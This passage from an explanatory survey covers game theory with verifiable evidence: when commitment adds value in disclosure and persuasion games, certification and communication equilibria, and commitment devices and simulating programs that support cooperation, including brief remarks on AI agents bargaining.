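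In their 2006 article, Glazer and Rubinstein removed the talk and let the speaker choose which evidence to show. The employer's best rule is then to hire anyone who shows a good record from the first or second job, which makes two mistakes among the eight types. This rule is also an equilibrium. If workers with good records in both of those jobs choose at random which one to show, two out of three workers who show a good first record deserve to be hired, and the same is true for the second. Only a worker with no other good record shows a good third record.

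But the same game also has an equilibrium that is worse for the employer. If every worker shows a good record at random, 4/7 of those who show one deserve the job, so she hires them all and makes three mistakes. The claim that commitment has no value therefore means only that the receiver's best equilibrium gives her as much as her best rule.

### More than two decisions

Sher (2011) extended the result to receivers who choose among more than two actions, such as how much to pay. He assumed that all types of sender have the same preferences and that the receiver's payoff is a concave function of the sender's utility, so each extra unit of utility for the sender benefits the receiver less, or harms the receiver more, than the one before.

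An example in the survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues shows why the shape of the receiver's payoff matters. The sender's type is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 is twice as likely as any other and has no evidence, while every other type can prove its number or stay silent. The receiver guesses the number, and the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible.

Suppose the receiver gets 1 for an exact guess and 0 otherwise. Type 1,000 is always silent, so 1,000 is her best guess after silence, whatever the others do. Everyone therefore stays silent, and she is right with probability 2/1001. If she could commit to guessing 0 after silence, every type with proof would show it, and she would be right with probability 999/1001.

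Now suppose she wants to minimise the squared error. Guessing 0 after silence then produces a very large error when the type is 1,000. Raising that guess to 1 reduces the error and gives no type a reason to stay silent. Raising it to 2 leads type 1 to stay silent, but the average of the silent types is still far above 2, so she gains overall. The same reasoning applies until types 1 to 61 are silent along with type 1,000. Their average is 61.76, so that is her best guess after silence even if she has promised nothing.

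Ben-Porath and colleagues trace the known results to one condition, which is that the receiver has a best rule under which she gets the same payoff whichever best reply the sender chooses. Commitment then has no value, provided each player has finitely many strategies or payoffs are suitably continuous. The condition holds whenever there are two outcomes and no type is indifferent between them, because every best reply gives each type the highest available probability of its preferred outcome. All best replies therefore lead to the same outcome probabilities.

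Lipman outlines the proof in his lectures. It uses a restricted game in which the receiver can choose any strategy, but the sender can choose only among his best replies to her best rule. This game has an equilibrium. If the rule is one of her best replies to the sender's equilibrium strategy, the rule and that strategy form an equilibrium of the original game. If not, her own equilibrium strategy must do better than the rule against the sender's strategy. She could then commit to following the rule almost always and her equilibrium strategy occasionally. The sender's strategy would still be a best reply, and she would get more than the best rule gives her, which is a contradiction.

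### A professor negotiates with a dean

These results do not explain why the players would settle on the receiver's best equilibrium. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) studies a class of problems in which a simple refinement selects that equilibrium.

In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. The professor may have evidence of his worth, which he can hide but not invent. With probability 50% he has none and is worth 60 on average. With probability 25% he has good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90. With probability 25% he has bad evidence, such as a rejection, and is worth 30.

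In equilibrium, the professor with good news shows it and earns 90. The one with bad news hides it, so the dean pays a silent professor

(50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50.

Suppose the dean could commit to a salary policy. To make the professor reveal bad news, she would have to pay at least as much for bad news as for silence. But she wants the information so that she can pay him less. Paying more for bad news than for silence would be worse for her than paying the same for both, and the best common salary is 50. She therefore can't do better by committing than she does in equilibrium.

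A second version replaces the professor with good news by two types, one of whom also has bad news. The dean's best policy leads to these results:

| Professor's evidence | Probability | Value | Evidence shown | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60 | None | 50 |
| A rejection | 25% | 30 | None | 50 |
| An acceptance | 20% | 102 | Acceptance | 90 |
| An acceptance and a rejection | 5% | 42 | Acceptance | 90 |

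This is again an equilibrium, but there is another in which nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone the average of 60. The second equilibrium holds only if the dean, on seeing an acceptance, would believe with probability at least 70% that the professor was also hiding a rejection. Sequential equilibrium allows this belief even though only one in five professors with an acceptance also has a rejection.

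### Truth-leaning equilibrium

Hart and colleagues rule out the second equilibrium by giving the truth a slight advantage. They change the game so that a sender who reveals everything gets a tiny bonus and must do so with at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium is truth-leaning if it is a limit of equilibria of such games as the bonuses and probabilities shrink to zero. In the problems they study, this is essentially the same as adding two requirements to Nash equilibrium:

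1. A type that can do no better than reveal everything does so.
2. After an unexpected message, the receiver believes that it is the whole truth.

If nobody were showing acceptances, the dean would take any professor who showed one at face value and pay 102, so the professor with only good news would show it.

A milder restriction would not be enough if it only required the receiver to respond to an unexpected message by keeping her original odds among the types that could send it. Hart and colleagues consider four equally likely types. One has no evidence and is worth 3, two have one document each and are worth 10 and 11, and the last has both documents and is worth 0. If all are silent, each gets the average of 6. Showing either document would get a type only 5 or 5.5, because the type worth 0 also has it, so everyone stays silent. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, the type worth 0 sometimes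 imitates one of the single-document types and sometimes the other, so that all three get 7, and the type without evidence gets 3.

Gieczewski and Titova's coalition-proofness also supports the truth-leaning outcome in these problems, without assuming any preference for the truth.

### The equivalence theorem

The theorem requires three conditions. First, every type of sender prefers a higher reward. Second, whatever the receiver believes about the type, her expected utility rises up to some ideal reward and falls beyond it. For squared error, the ideal reward is the sender's expected value. Third, each type can reveal all its evidence or pass for any type that has only part of it. The set of types that θ can pass for, M(θ), therefore includes θ itself and satisfies the nested range condition. A type with more evidence need not have a higher value.

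Hart and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the truth-leaning outcome and the outcome of the receiver's best rule are each unique and are the same. They consider only rules that assign a definite reward to each message.

The proof starts by supposing that, in a truth-leaning equilibrium, type t passes for type s. Type s then reveals everything, because any better message available to s was also available to t. Type t must be getting more than its value, since the receiver would give t exactly that value for revealing the whole truth. Every type that imitates s is therefore worth less than the reward for s. With squared error, this reward equals the average value of all types that send that message, so s must be worth at least as much as the reward.

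No truthful rule does better than the equilibrium on this group. Every member can pass for s, so none can get less than s does. Let α be the reward s receives, which is therefore the lowest in the group. The best α is the average value of the members who receive it. The imitators are all worth less than the group's average, so leaving some of them out can only raise the average, and the best α is at least the average for the whole group. Anyone who gets more than α is an imitator, whose reward exceeds their value by even more than α does. The receiver therefore does best to give every member the group's average value, as she does in equilibrium. The same argument works for every group (a type that randomises counts partly in several), so no truthful rule improves on the equilibrium. By the nested range condition, no other rule does either.

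Hart and colleagues apply this to companies that decide what to disclose to investors. The usual equilibria in models of such disclosure, including Dye's, have the same outcomes as truth-leaning ones, so no commitment could help the market distinguish good companies from bad ones any better. They also argue that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, because a rule against doing so can't match punishment to guilt any better. England has allowed such inferences in some circumstances since 1994. But the argument concerns only the accuracy of verdicts, and people also defend the right to silence as a protection against coercion.

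### How the equivalence breaks

For commitment to add nothing, the professors must all want the same thing. In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, a professor with no evidence is worth 60 and wants as high a salary as possible. An equally likely professor with bad news is worth 30 but wants a salary close to 50, perhaps because higher salaries come with unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the only equilibrium is for both to stay silent and receive 45. A dean who can commit could pay 30 for bad news and 75 for silence. The professor with bad news would reveal it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean would then overpay one professor by 15 and pay the other exactly what they are worth, instead of being wrong by 15 about both. She could do better still by paying 35 for bad news and 65 for silence. But without commitment, she would cut the salary for silence to 60 once she knew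 that only the professor without evidence was silent, and the professor with bad news would then prefer to hide it.

If the nested range condition fails, truth-leaning may no longer select the best equilibrium. Suppose three equally likely types are worth 0, 2 and 4. Each can report its true worth. The type worth 0 can also report "4", and the type worth 4 can also report "2", but the type worth 0 cannot report "2". The receiver's best rule pays 3 for the report "2" and nothing for any other. The type worth 4 then reports "2", and the total squared error across the three types is 2. A truthful rule must pay the type worth 0 at least as much as the type worth 4, and the type worth 4 at least as much as the type worth 2. The best truthful rule pays every type 2, for a total squared error of 8. Both outcomes are limits of equilibria in which the truth has a slight advantage. So the receiver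 can get the better outcome without commitment, but a preference for the truth does not guarantee it.

### Several agents who compete for one decision

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the equivalence to any number of agents. For example, the decision-maker could be a dean with one post to give, and the agents could be departments that each know privately how good their own candidate is.

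They assume that the agents' types are independent, and that each agent has normal evidence and can prove facts only about its own type. All types of an agent must agree on which outcomes are equally good, although some may want the opposite of what others want. Agent i's utility from outcome a is therefore uᵢ(a) for some types and −uᵢ(a) for the rest. The receiver's utility must have the form

u₀(a) + Σ uᵢ(a)vᵢ(θᵢ),

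where vᵢ(θᵢ) is the weight she gives to uᵢ(a) when agent i's type is θᵢ. For the post, uᵢ(a) is 1 if department i gets it and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ(θᵢ) is the value of its candidate. These assumptions also cover a task that some employees want and others want to avoid. They exclude the professor who wants a salary of 50, because he is equally happy with 40 and 60 and the other professor is not.

Under these assumptions, at least one optimal mechanism uses no lotteries and has the same outcome as an equilibrium without commitment. To find that equilibrium, Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a separate game with each agent, in which the receiver only tries to estimate vᵢ with the smallest squared error. In the equilibrium, each agent uses its strategy from its own game, and the receiver chooses the best outcome given her estimates.

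Suppose both candidates' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The history department can prove its candidate's value with probability 50%, and the physics department with probability 80%. With Dye's evidence structure, the dean estimates a silent department's candidate at 41.4 for history and 30.9 for physics, and each department reveals only values above the estimate for its own candidate. If physics proves nothing above 41.4, history gets the post even if it stays silent. If physics proves a value above 41.4, the post goes to the department that proves the higher value. History is favoured because it is less likely to have evidence, so its silence is a weaker sign that its candidate's value is low.

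The dean cannot improve on this outcome by committing to a rule in advance, for the same reason as in the salary example. If a department could prove that its candidate is better than the dean's estimate when the department shows no proof, it would do so. A department with a worse candidate would reveal that only in return for a better chance of the post, whereas the dean would use the information to lower that chance.

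The equilibrium is also robust, in that neither department needs to know anything about the other. Whatever physics does, history wants the dean's estimate of its candidate to be as high as possible. The departments could therefore speak in any order without changing the result. In the corresponding truthful mechanism, honesty is optimal for each department whatever the other reports or shows. This would no longer hold if the candidates' values were correlated, because the dean would want to use one department's report to check the other's.

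Commitment becomes necessary if the departments have no evidence and the dean must pay to investigate their claims. The survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues describes an optimal mechanism that again favours one department. If any other department claims a value above a threshold, the dean investigates whichever department made the highest claim, and gives it the post if the claim is true. But if this makes the departments honest, the dean expects to find no lies and would rather not pay to investigate. Unless the dean has committed to investigating anyway, the departments will foresee this and lie.

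### A laboratory test

Glazer and Rubinstein's equivalence concerns the best of many equilibria, so it does not predict what people will do. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested Glazer and Rubinstein's two problems with 192 participants at the University of Nottingham, who played 30 rounds with changing partners.

In each round, the sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and reported the values to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then saw one card. In one treatment the receiver chose which card, and in the other the sender did. The receiver earned a point for accepting when the cards totaled at least 11 or rejecting when they totaled less. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. Receivers could not commit to a rule.

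In theory, a receiver who could commit would do equally well in both treatments. One of her best rules is to accept only if she sees a card of at least 7. If senders respond optimally, she makes the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81% of the time. In both treatments, this is also an equilibrium outcome without commitment.

Participants came fairly close. Receivers were right 76.7% of the time when senders chose which card to show and 78.2% when receivers chose, a difference that was not statistically significant. A receiver who always rejected would have been right about 56% of the time. Senders with bad hands told the truth only a fifth of the time. When senders claimed a good hand and could choose which card to show, they showed their higher card 96% of the time. When receivers could choose, they checked the card claimed to be higher only 65% of the time.

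Burdea and colleagues calculated how receivers should have responded to the senders' actual behaviour. When senders chose the card, the receiver's best response would have been right 82.7% of the time, and accepting only when the sender claimed a good hand and showed at least a 7 would have been right 82.2% of the time. When receivers chose, a similar rule, which also required the higher claim to be true, would have been right 84.8% of the time, against a maximum of 85.3%. Both rules are among Glazer and Rubinstein's best commitment rules.

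No treatment let receivers commit to a rule, so the experiment does not measure the value of commitment. But a receiver who had promised to follow one of these rules could have gained almost nothing by breaking that promise. Receivers lost mainly because they were inconsistent in what they checked and accepted.

### When the sender would like to commit

A sender might also want to commit, before he learns his type, to what he will disclose in each case. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, ask when this would help a sender who can prove any true statement. In their model, the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, which all types of sender rank in the same strict order.

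The sender can do as well without commitment as with it if and only if at least one of the best outcomes he could achieve with commitment meets two conditions. First, the outcome must be deterministic, meaning that each type leads to one action for certain. Second, it must give every type at least what that type would get by proving the whole truth if the receiver, when indifferent between actions, chose the one worst for the sender.

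Suppose a product's quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a buyer will buy if she expects at least 60. A seller who could commit would disclose only whether quality was at least 20. The buyer would expect an average of 60 from products with quality of at least 20 and buy them, so the seller would sell 80% of the time. He can achieve this without commitment, because only a seller whose product has a quality of at least 20 can prove that it does.

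The buyer does not need commitment in this game either. Her best rule is to buy only when the seller proves a quality of at least 60, and this is also an equilibrium without commitment if she holds sceptical beliefs. Sales then fall to 40%. The buyer and the seller can each get their best commitment outcome in equilibrium, but in different equilibria.

The first condition fails if quality is 100 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. A seller who could commit would recommend every good product and 2/7 of the bad ones. A recommended product would then be good with probability 60%, which is enough for the buyer to buy it, so the seller would make a sale half the time. Without commitment, a seller with a bad product would always recommend it, and only good products would sell. Titova and Zhang show that the problem disappears if chance determines which messages are available, for example if 2/7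 of bad products get the same certificate as good ones. With a continuous range of types, a deterministic best outcome always exists.

The second condition can fail when there are more than two actions. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, and the buyer buys one unit if she is at least 50% sure of high quality and two if she is at least 90% sure. The seller earns 10 from one unit and 11 from two. With commitment, he would reveal nothing and always earn 10. Without commitment, he would prove high quality to earn 11, but would then earn nothing when quality is low, so he would average only 5.5. With two actions, some best outcome always meets the second condition, so commitment has no value to the sender if the range of types is also continuous.

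Titova and Zhang also describe work by Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) on senders who favour uncertainty, meaning that no type ever gains by revealing everything. The sender's preferences may depend on his type. Under further conditions, the payoffs he can get in equilibrium are virtually the same as with commitment. The incumbent in Gieczewski and Titova's election is a simple example of a sender who favours uncertainty, because he loses if the voter learns which challenger is better. He can win by saying nothing, with or without commitment.

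## What can players achieve when they can prove their types to one another without a designer?

In most of the problems so far, a designer or a receiver chooses the outcome. When two countries dispute a territory or two firms want to split a market, nobody has that role. Each side has private information and chooses its own actions, so the result depends on what they can prove to each other and whether they can commit to an agreement.

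### A mediator who can only advise

A communication equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players exchange private messages with a neutral mediator before they act. The mediator can pass on information and recommend actions but cannot impose anything. By Myerson's general revelation principle, a theorist needs to consider only equilibria in which the players report their types truthfully and obey the mediator's recommendations. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* describes communication equilibrium as the limit of what players can achieve by communicating.

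That limit can be very low. Forges and Koessler (2006), in *Long Persuasion Games*, give an example with an expert, whose two possible types are equally likely, and a decision-maker, who chooses one of five actions:

| Action | Expert's payoff if θ1 | Decision-maker's payoff if θ1 | Expert's payoff if θ2 | Decision-maker's payoff if θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| a2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
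| a3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| a4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| a5 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If the decision-maker learns nothing, she chooses a3, and the expert gets 0. Both players would gain if she knew the expert's type, because she would then choose a5 for θ1 and a1 for θ2. But each type would rather be mistaken for the other, since θ1 would then get 5 and θ2 would get 6. If the expert can only talk, the decision-maker always chooses a3, even with a mediator's help.

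Now suppose the expert can prove its type to the mediator or stay silent. The mediator recommends a5 after proof of θ1, a1 after proof of θ2, and a3 after silence. Proof gives θ1 a payoff of 2 and θ2 a payoff of 1, while silence gives each type 0, so both types prove who they are. This outcome is a certification equilibrium, an idea that Forges and Koessler (2003) introduced in *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types* by letting the reports each player can send depend on what that player knows.

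To compare the two kinds of equilibrium, let U(q(θ′), θ) be the payoff that type θ expects from the recommendations the mediator makes for type θ′. If the expert can only talk, truthful reporting requires

U(q(θ), θ) ≥ U(q(θ′), θ) for all types θ and θ′.

If every type can prove itself, the mediator only needs some punishment y, recommended after silence, such that

U(q(θ), θ) ≥ U(y, θ) for every type θ.

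This requirement is easier to satisfy than the one for talk. Any plan that meets the requirement for talk also meets this one, because the recommendations for any one type can serve as the punishment.

Starting from cheap talk, either adding or removing messages can let the players achieve more. If we give type θ1 a certificate that θ2 lacks, θ1 can prove that it is not θ2. If we instead prevent θ2 from reporting "θ1", that report becomes a certificate. Neither change destroys a truthful communication equilibrium, because the mediator can ignore an extra certificate, and preventing a lie only removes a way to deviate.

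Without a mediator to keep it private, a new certificate can rule out an equilibrium, as the job applicant's certificate did.

The simple form, in which players report truthfully and obey, fails under some restrictions on reports. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm prove that it holds if the reports satisfy the nested range condition and every player can always tell the truth or say nothing. A computer can then find the best equilibrium for any given objective in polynomial time, even in games with many moves. The same problem is NP-hard for several other kinds of equilibrium, in which the mediator cannot receive and remember messages.

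If the evidence is not normal, the mediator may have to hear a claim and then ask for a particular proof, as in Bull and Watson's three stages. *Bilateral communication and Hard evidence* (Ayouni, 2017) studies a designer who faces one agent whose preferences don't depend on its type. In this setting, asking for a particular proof lets the designer implement more if and only if the evidence is not normal.

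### Talking first and proving later

Without a mediator, the timing of proof can matter. If the expert in the example can send only one message to the decision-maker, neither type can get a payoff above 2 in equilibrium. Both get 2 in an equilibrium where θ2 stays silent and θ1 proves its type with probability 1/3. After silence, the decision-maker assigns probability 2/5 to θ1, so she is indifferent between a2 and a3, and she chooses a2 with probability 2/3.

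Forges and Koessler show that a longer conversation gives both types of expert a payoff of 3. The expert first makes an unproven claim about its type, which is true with probability 3/4. If the claim is "θ2", the decision-maker chooses a2, which is worth 3 to either type. If the claim is "θ1", they toss a coin. On heads, she chooses a4, her best action when she believes θ1 with probability 3/4. On tails, the expert proves its type, and she chooses a5 or a1. If the expert refuses to prove its type, she chooses a3.

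After claiming to be θ1, type θ1 expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and type θ2 expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. Neither type cares which claim it makes, so both are willing to make the true one three times in four. The decision-maker's average payoff also rises, from 7 to about 8.3. If the expert proved its type at once, she would lose the doubt that makes her willing to choose a2 or a4. The two players can toss the coin themselves by each saying one of two words at the same time and counting a match as heads.

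### Devices that respond to other devices

Advice is not enough when a player would gain by ignoring it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces one remedy to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer may need to commit to a conditional choice.

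In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical and defects otherwise, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

In 2010, Kalai and colleagues extended the idea to commitment devices of any kind, for players without private information. Celik and Peters summarise the two-player result in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*. Such devices can support any joint plan that gives each player at least their minmax payoff, which is the most a player can get when the other tries to keep that payoff as low as possible.

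Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, lets the players have private types. A folk theorem is a result that describes all the payoffs that players can get in equilibrium, usually a large set. Let a joint plan μ specify the players' actions, possibly random, for each combination of types θ, and let xᵢ(θᵢ) be the payoff that player i expects from the plan when of type θᵢ. Forges proves that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet three conditions:

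1. They are feasible, meaning that some joint plan produces them.
2. They are interim individually rational. For each player i, the others have a punishment τ, which may depend on their own types but not on i's, such that no type of i can expect more than xᵢ(θᵢ) from its best action against τ.
3. They are incentive compatible, meaning that no type would expect more if the plan treated it as a different type.

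"Interim" refers to the time when players know their own types but not one another's. In symbols, individual rationality requires

xᵢ(θᵢ) ≥ maxₐ E[uᵢ(θ, a, τ(θ₋ᵢ)) | θᵢ] for every type θᵢ,

where a is player i's action and θ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types. The same punishment has to deter every type of player i, because the punishers may not know which one they face.

Incentive compatibility is necessary because the players in Forges's model cannot prove their types. A player of one type can always submit the device that another type would have submitted, and the other players' devices cannot distinguish the two types.

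In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let each player's device choose both an action and which other players will learn its owner's type. Both choices can depend on the other players' devices. Players can keep their types private, but anything they disclose must be true. A weak player therefore cannot get the treatment meant for a strong one by submitting the strong player's device, because that device would disclose the weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational, so they no longer have to be incentive compatible.

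Proving types to one another can make efficient trade possible. In Myerson's sale, splitting the difference failed only because the traders would lie about their values. With devices that disclose both values, splitting the difference is an equilibrium. Refusing to trade is enough to punish a trader who deviates, because every type expects to profit from the plan.

### Why nobody gains by submitting a different device

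To prove that every such payoff is possible, we take a plan μ that produces it and give each player a device. If all the other players have submitted their intended devices, the device discloses its owner's type to them and plays the owner's part in μ. If one player has submitted something else, the device discloses the type to everyone except that player and carries out the punishment τ.

We first check that the players know the types each device requires. If nobody deviates, every player knows all the types, so they can follow μ. If player i deviates, the others still know one another's types, which is all that τ requires.

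Finally, no player gains by deviating. If player i switches to another device, the others respond with τ, whatever the new device does or discloses. Player i then gets at most what its best action against τ would give, which by individual rationality is no more than xᵢ(θᵢ). This holds for every type, so the devices form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, any equilibrium payoffs are feasible because the devices together form a joint plan. These payoffs are also individually rational because a player can always refuse to commit and then choose an action freely. The other devices can respond to the refusal but not to the action that follows, so every type faces the same punishment and can choose its best action against it. If some type could do better this way than in the equilibrium, it would refuse to commit.

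The players must hide their types from a deviator because the punishment may work only while the deviator is uncertain. Suppose an incumbent firm has secretly prepared to fight a rival in one of two markets, each equally likely. The rival gets 0 if it enters that market and 1 if it enters the other. It will accept an agreement worth 0.6, since entering blindly is worth only 0.5 on average. But if the incumbent's device disclosed its preparations to a rival that rejected the agreement, the rival could enter the other market and get 1.

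In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes proposed devices that disclose players' types and punish players who do not disclose theirs. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, these devices leave the punishers open to exploitation because they disclose types unconditionally, so the players can achieve fewer payoffs than they could with conditional disclosure.

### A war that inspections cannot prevent

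DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the value of conditional disclosure with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 does not.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, fighting costs each country 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.2 if weak. War is then worth 0.5 to a strong country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one. An offer of 0.5 would always avoid war but leave country 1 with only 0.5. If country 2 is strong with probability 1/4, country 1 does better to offer 0.1. The weak type accepts, the strong type fights, and country 1 gets

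¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.75.

In general, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, find that country 1 makes the low offer whenever the probability that country 2 is strong is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

where p_S and p_W are the strong and weak types' chances of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of fighting. With the numbers above, this is 2/3.

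A strong country 2 could avoid war by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Suppose that if country 1 launches a surprise attack on the weak point, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.2, while if it attacks the other place, it loses 0.1. Country 1 will then attack only after an inspection. A strong country 2 that admitted inspectors would get an offer of 0.5 and then lose 0.2 in the attack, leaving it with 0.3. Fighting is worth 0.5, so the strong type has a good reason to stay silent, and sceptical beliefs do not lead to full disclosure here.

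With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits to offering 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one, and to leaving the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.4 against it instead of the 0.3 it would get from war. Forges's devices could not achieve this, because a weak country 2 would pose as strong to get 0.6.

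If inspectors could measure the army's strength without finding the weak point, country 2 would not need conditional disclosure, because sceptical beliefs would be enough to induce it to reveal its strength. It could keep the weak point's location secret, since the size of the offer does not depend on it. More generally, DiGiovanni and Clifton find that players who can disclose any part of their information, but only unconditionally, can still use Forges's devices. The payoffs must then be incentive compatible with respect to whatever remains private.

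That requirement can still rule out agreements that both players would like. In one example, two firms bid for a good and both pay their bids, even the loser. Each firm's valuation is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, and each bids half the square of its valuation. Firms with valuations of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore bid 0.32 and 0.08, which leaves them with 0.48 and −0.08. If they agreed instead that the firm with the higher valuation would bid 0.01 and the other nothing, their payoffs would be 0.79 and 0. Without proof, the firm with the lower valuation would exaggerate it to get the good.

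### Programs that simulate one another

The devices in the proof recognise one another by identity, so each cooperates only with the exact devices in the equilibrium. Peters and Szentes objected that this makes such agreements fragile. The devices would punish a program that contains one extra space, even if it would behave in the same way.

A program can instead respond to what the other program does, but it may then never finish running. If each program cooperates only after checking that the other will, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on. Caspar Oesterheld solved this for the prisoner's dilemma in 2019 with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates unconditionally. Each simulation above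 it copies that choice, so both programs cooperate with probability 1.

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt this program to private information. Their version usually carries out its part of the plan only if simulations show that the other programs disclose their types and carry out theirs. It discloses its owner's type to another player only if that player's program discloses in return and either cooperates or joins in a punishment. With a small probability, it carries out its part without making all these checks.

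Private information makes it harder to end the chain of simulations. A program cannot cooperate unconditionally, because the right action may depend on types that have not yet been disclosed to it. It therefore runs the other disclosure programs but stops each one as soon as it would simulate any program. The number of simulations also grows exponentially with the depth of the chain, so DiGiovanni and Clifton use a shared random signal to make all the programs at a given depth stop checking together. The signal does not reveal a program's depth, because a program with that information could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

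If all the players use this program, they follow the plan with certainty. A deviator can gain a little when the others happen to cooperate without checking, but the expected gain is at most

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, this is about 2% of ū, and if ε is 0.1%, it is about 0.2%. A smaller ε gives better protection but makes the chain of simulations longer.

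DiGiovanni and Clifton present these results as an upper bound on how well advanced computer agents could cooperate, and as an idealised standard for bargaining without a trusted third party. In 2023 they judged that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough, or could make strong enough conditional commitments, to meet that standard. They believed that neural networks could implement the program, but left open how.

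### What the players need before they start

The folk theorem assumes that every player can prove its exact type. This is a strong assumption because a type includes preferences as well as facts that an inspector could check. A firm may be able to prove what it owns but not how much it values a contract. If one type can present all the evidence that another can, it can pose as that type, and the incentive constraint against doing so applies again, even with DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices.

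Computer agents may instead reveal too much, because another agent that reads a program's code to check its commitments may also find the owner's private information there. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the commitments and the private information in separate modules, or placing copies of the agents in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only the actions and disclosures that the devices allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Each agent would still have to show that the code it shared controls its behaviour.

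The devices must also bind their owners to punishments they would rather not carry out. In the war example, country 2 punishes country 1 for refusing the agreement by rejecting every offer. If country 1 then offered 0.15, a weak country 2 would prefer to accept, since war is worth only 0.1 to it. The threat works only if the device makes country 2 reject the offer anyway. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes enforce cooperation without devices, but *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* finds that repetition does not replace every binding agreement. In the class of games it covers, which includes contributions to public goods, cooperation in the one-shot game can achieve everything that infinite repetition can, as well as some outcomes that repetition cannot.

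There are many equilibria even with perfect devices, and the players may disagree about which is best. The agreement that gives country 2 either 0.6 or 0.2 is worth 0.70 to country 1 on average, less than the 0.75 it would get without devices. This agreement is still an equilibrium because war with both types would give country 1 only 0.60. Country 1 would prefer an agreement that gives country 2 either 0.5 or 0.1, the same as country 2 would get from war, and leaves country 1 with 0.80 on average. Both agreements avoid war and satisfy the theorem's two conditions.

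Programs that simulate one another partly answer Peters and Szentes's objection, since they can cooperate with programs written differently. But they still check whether the others' actions fit a particular plan. If country 1's program accepts only the agreement worth 0.80 to it and country 2's accepts only the one worth 0.70, each will treat the other as a deviator, and the countries may go to war although both programs were written to prevent it. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect similar difficulties between AI systems from different developers, which may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate in advance.
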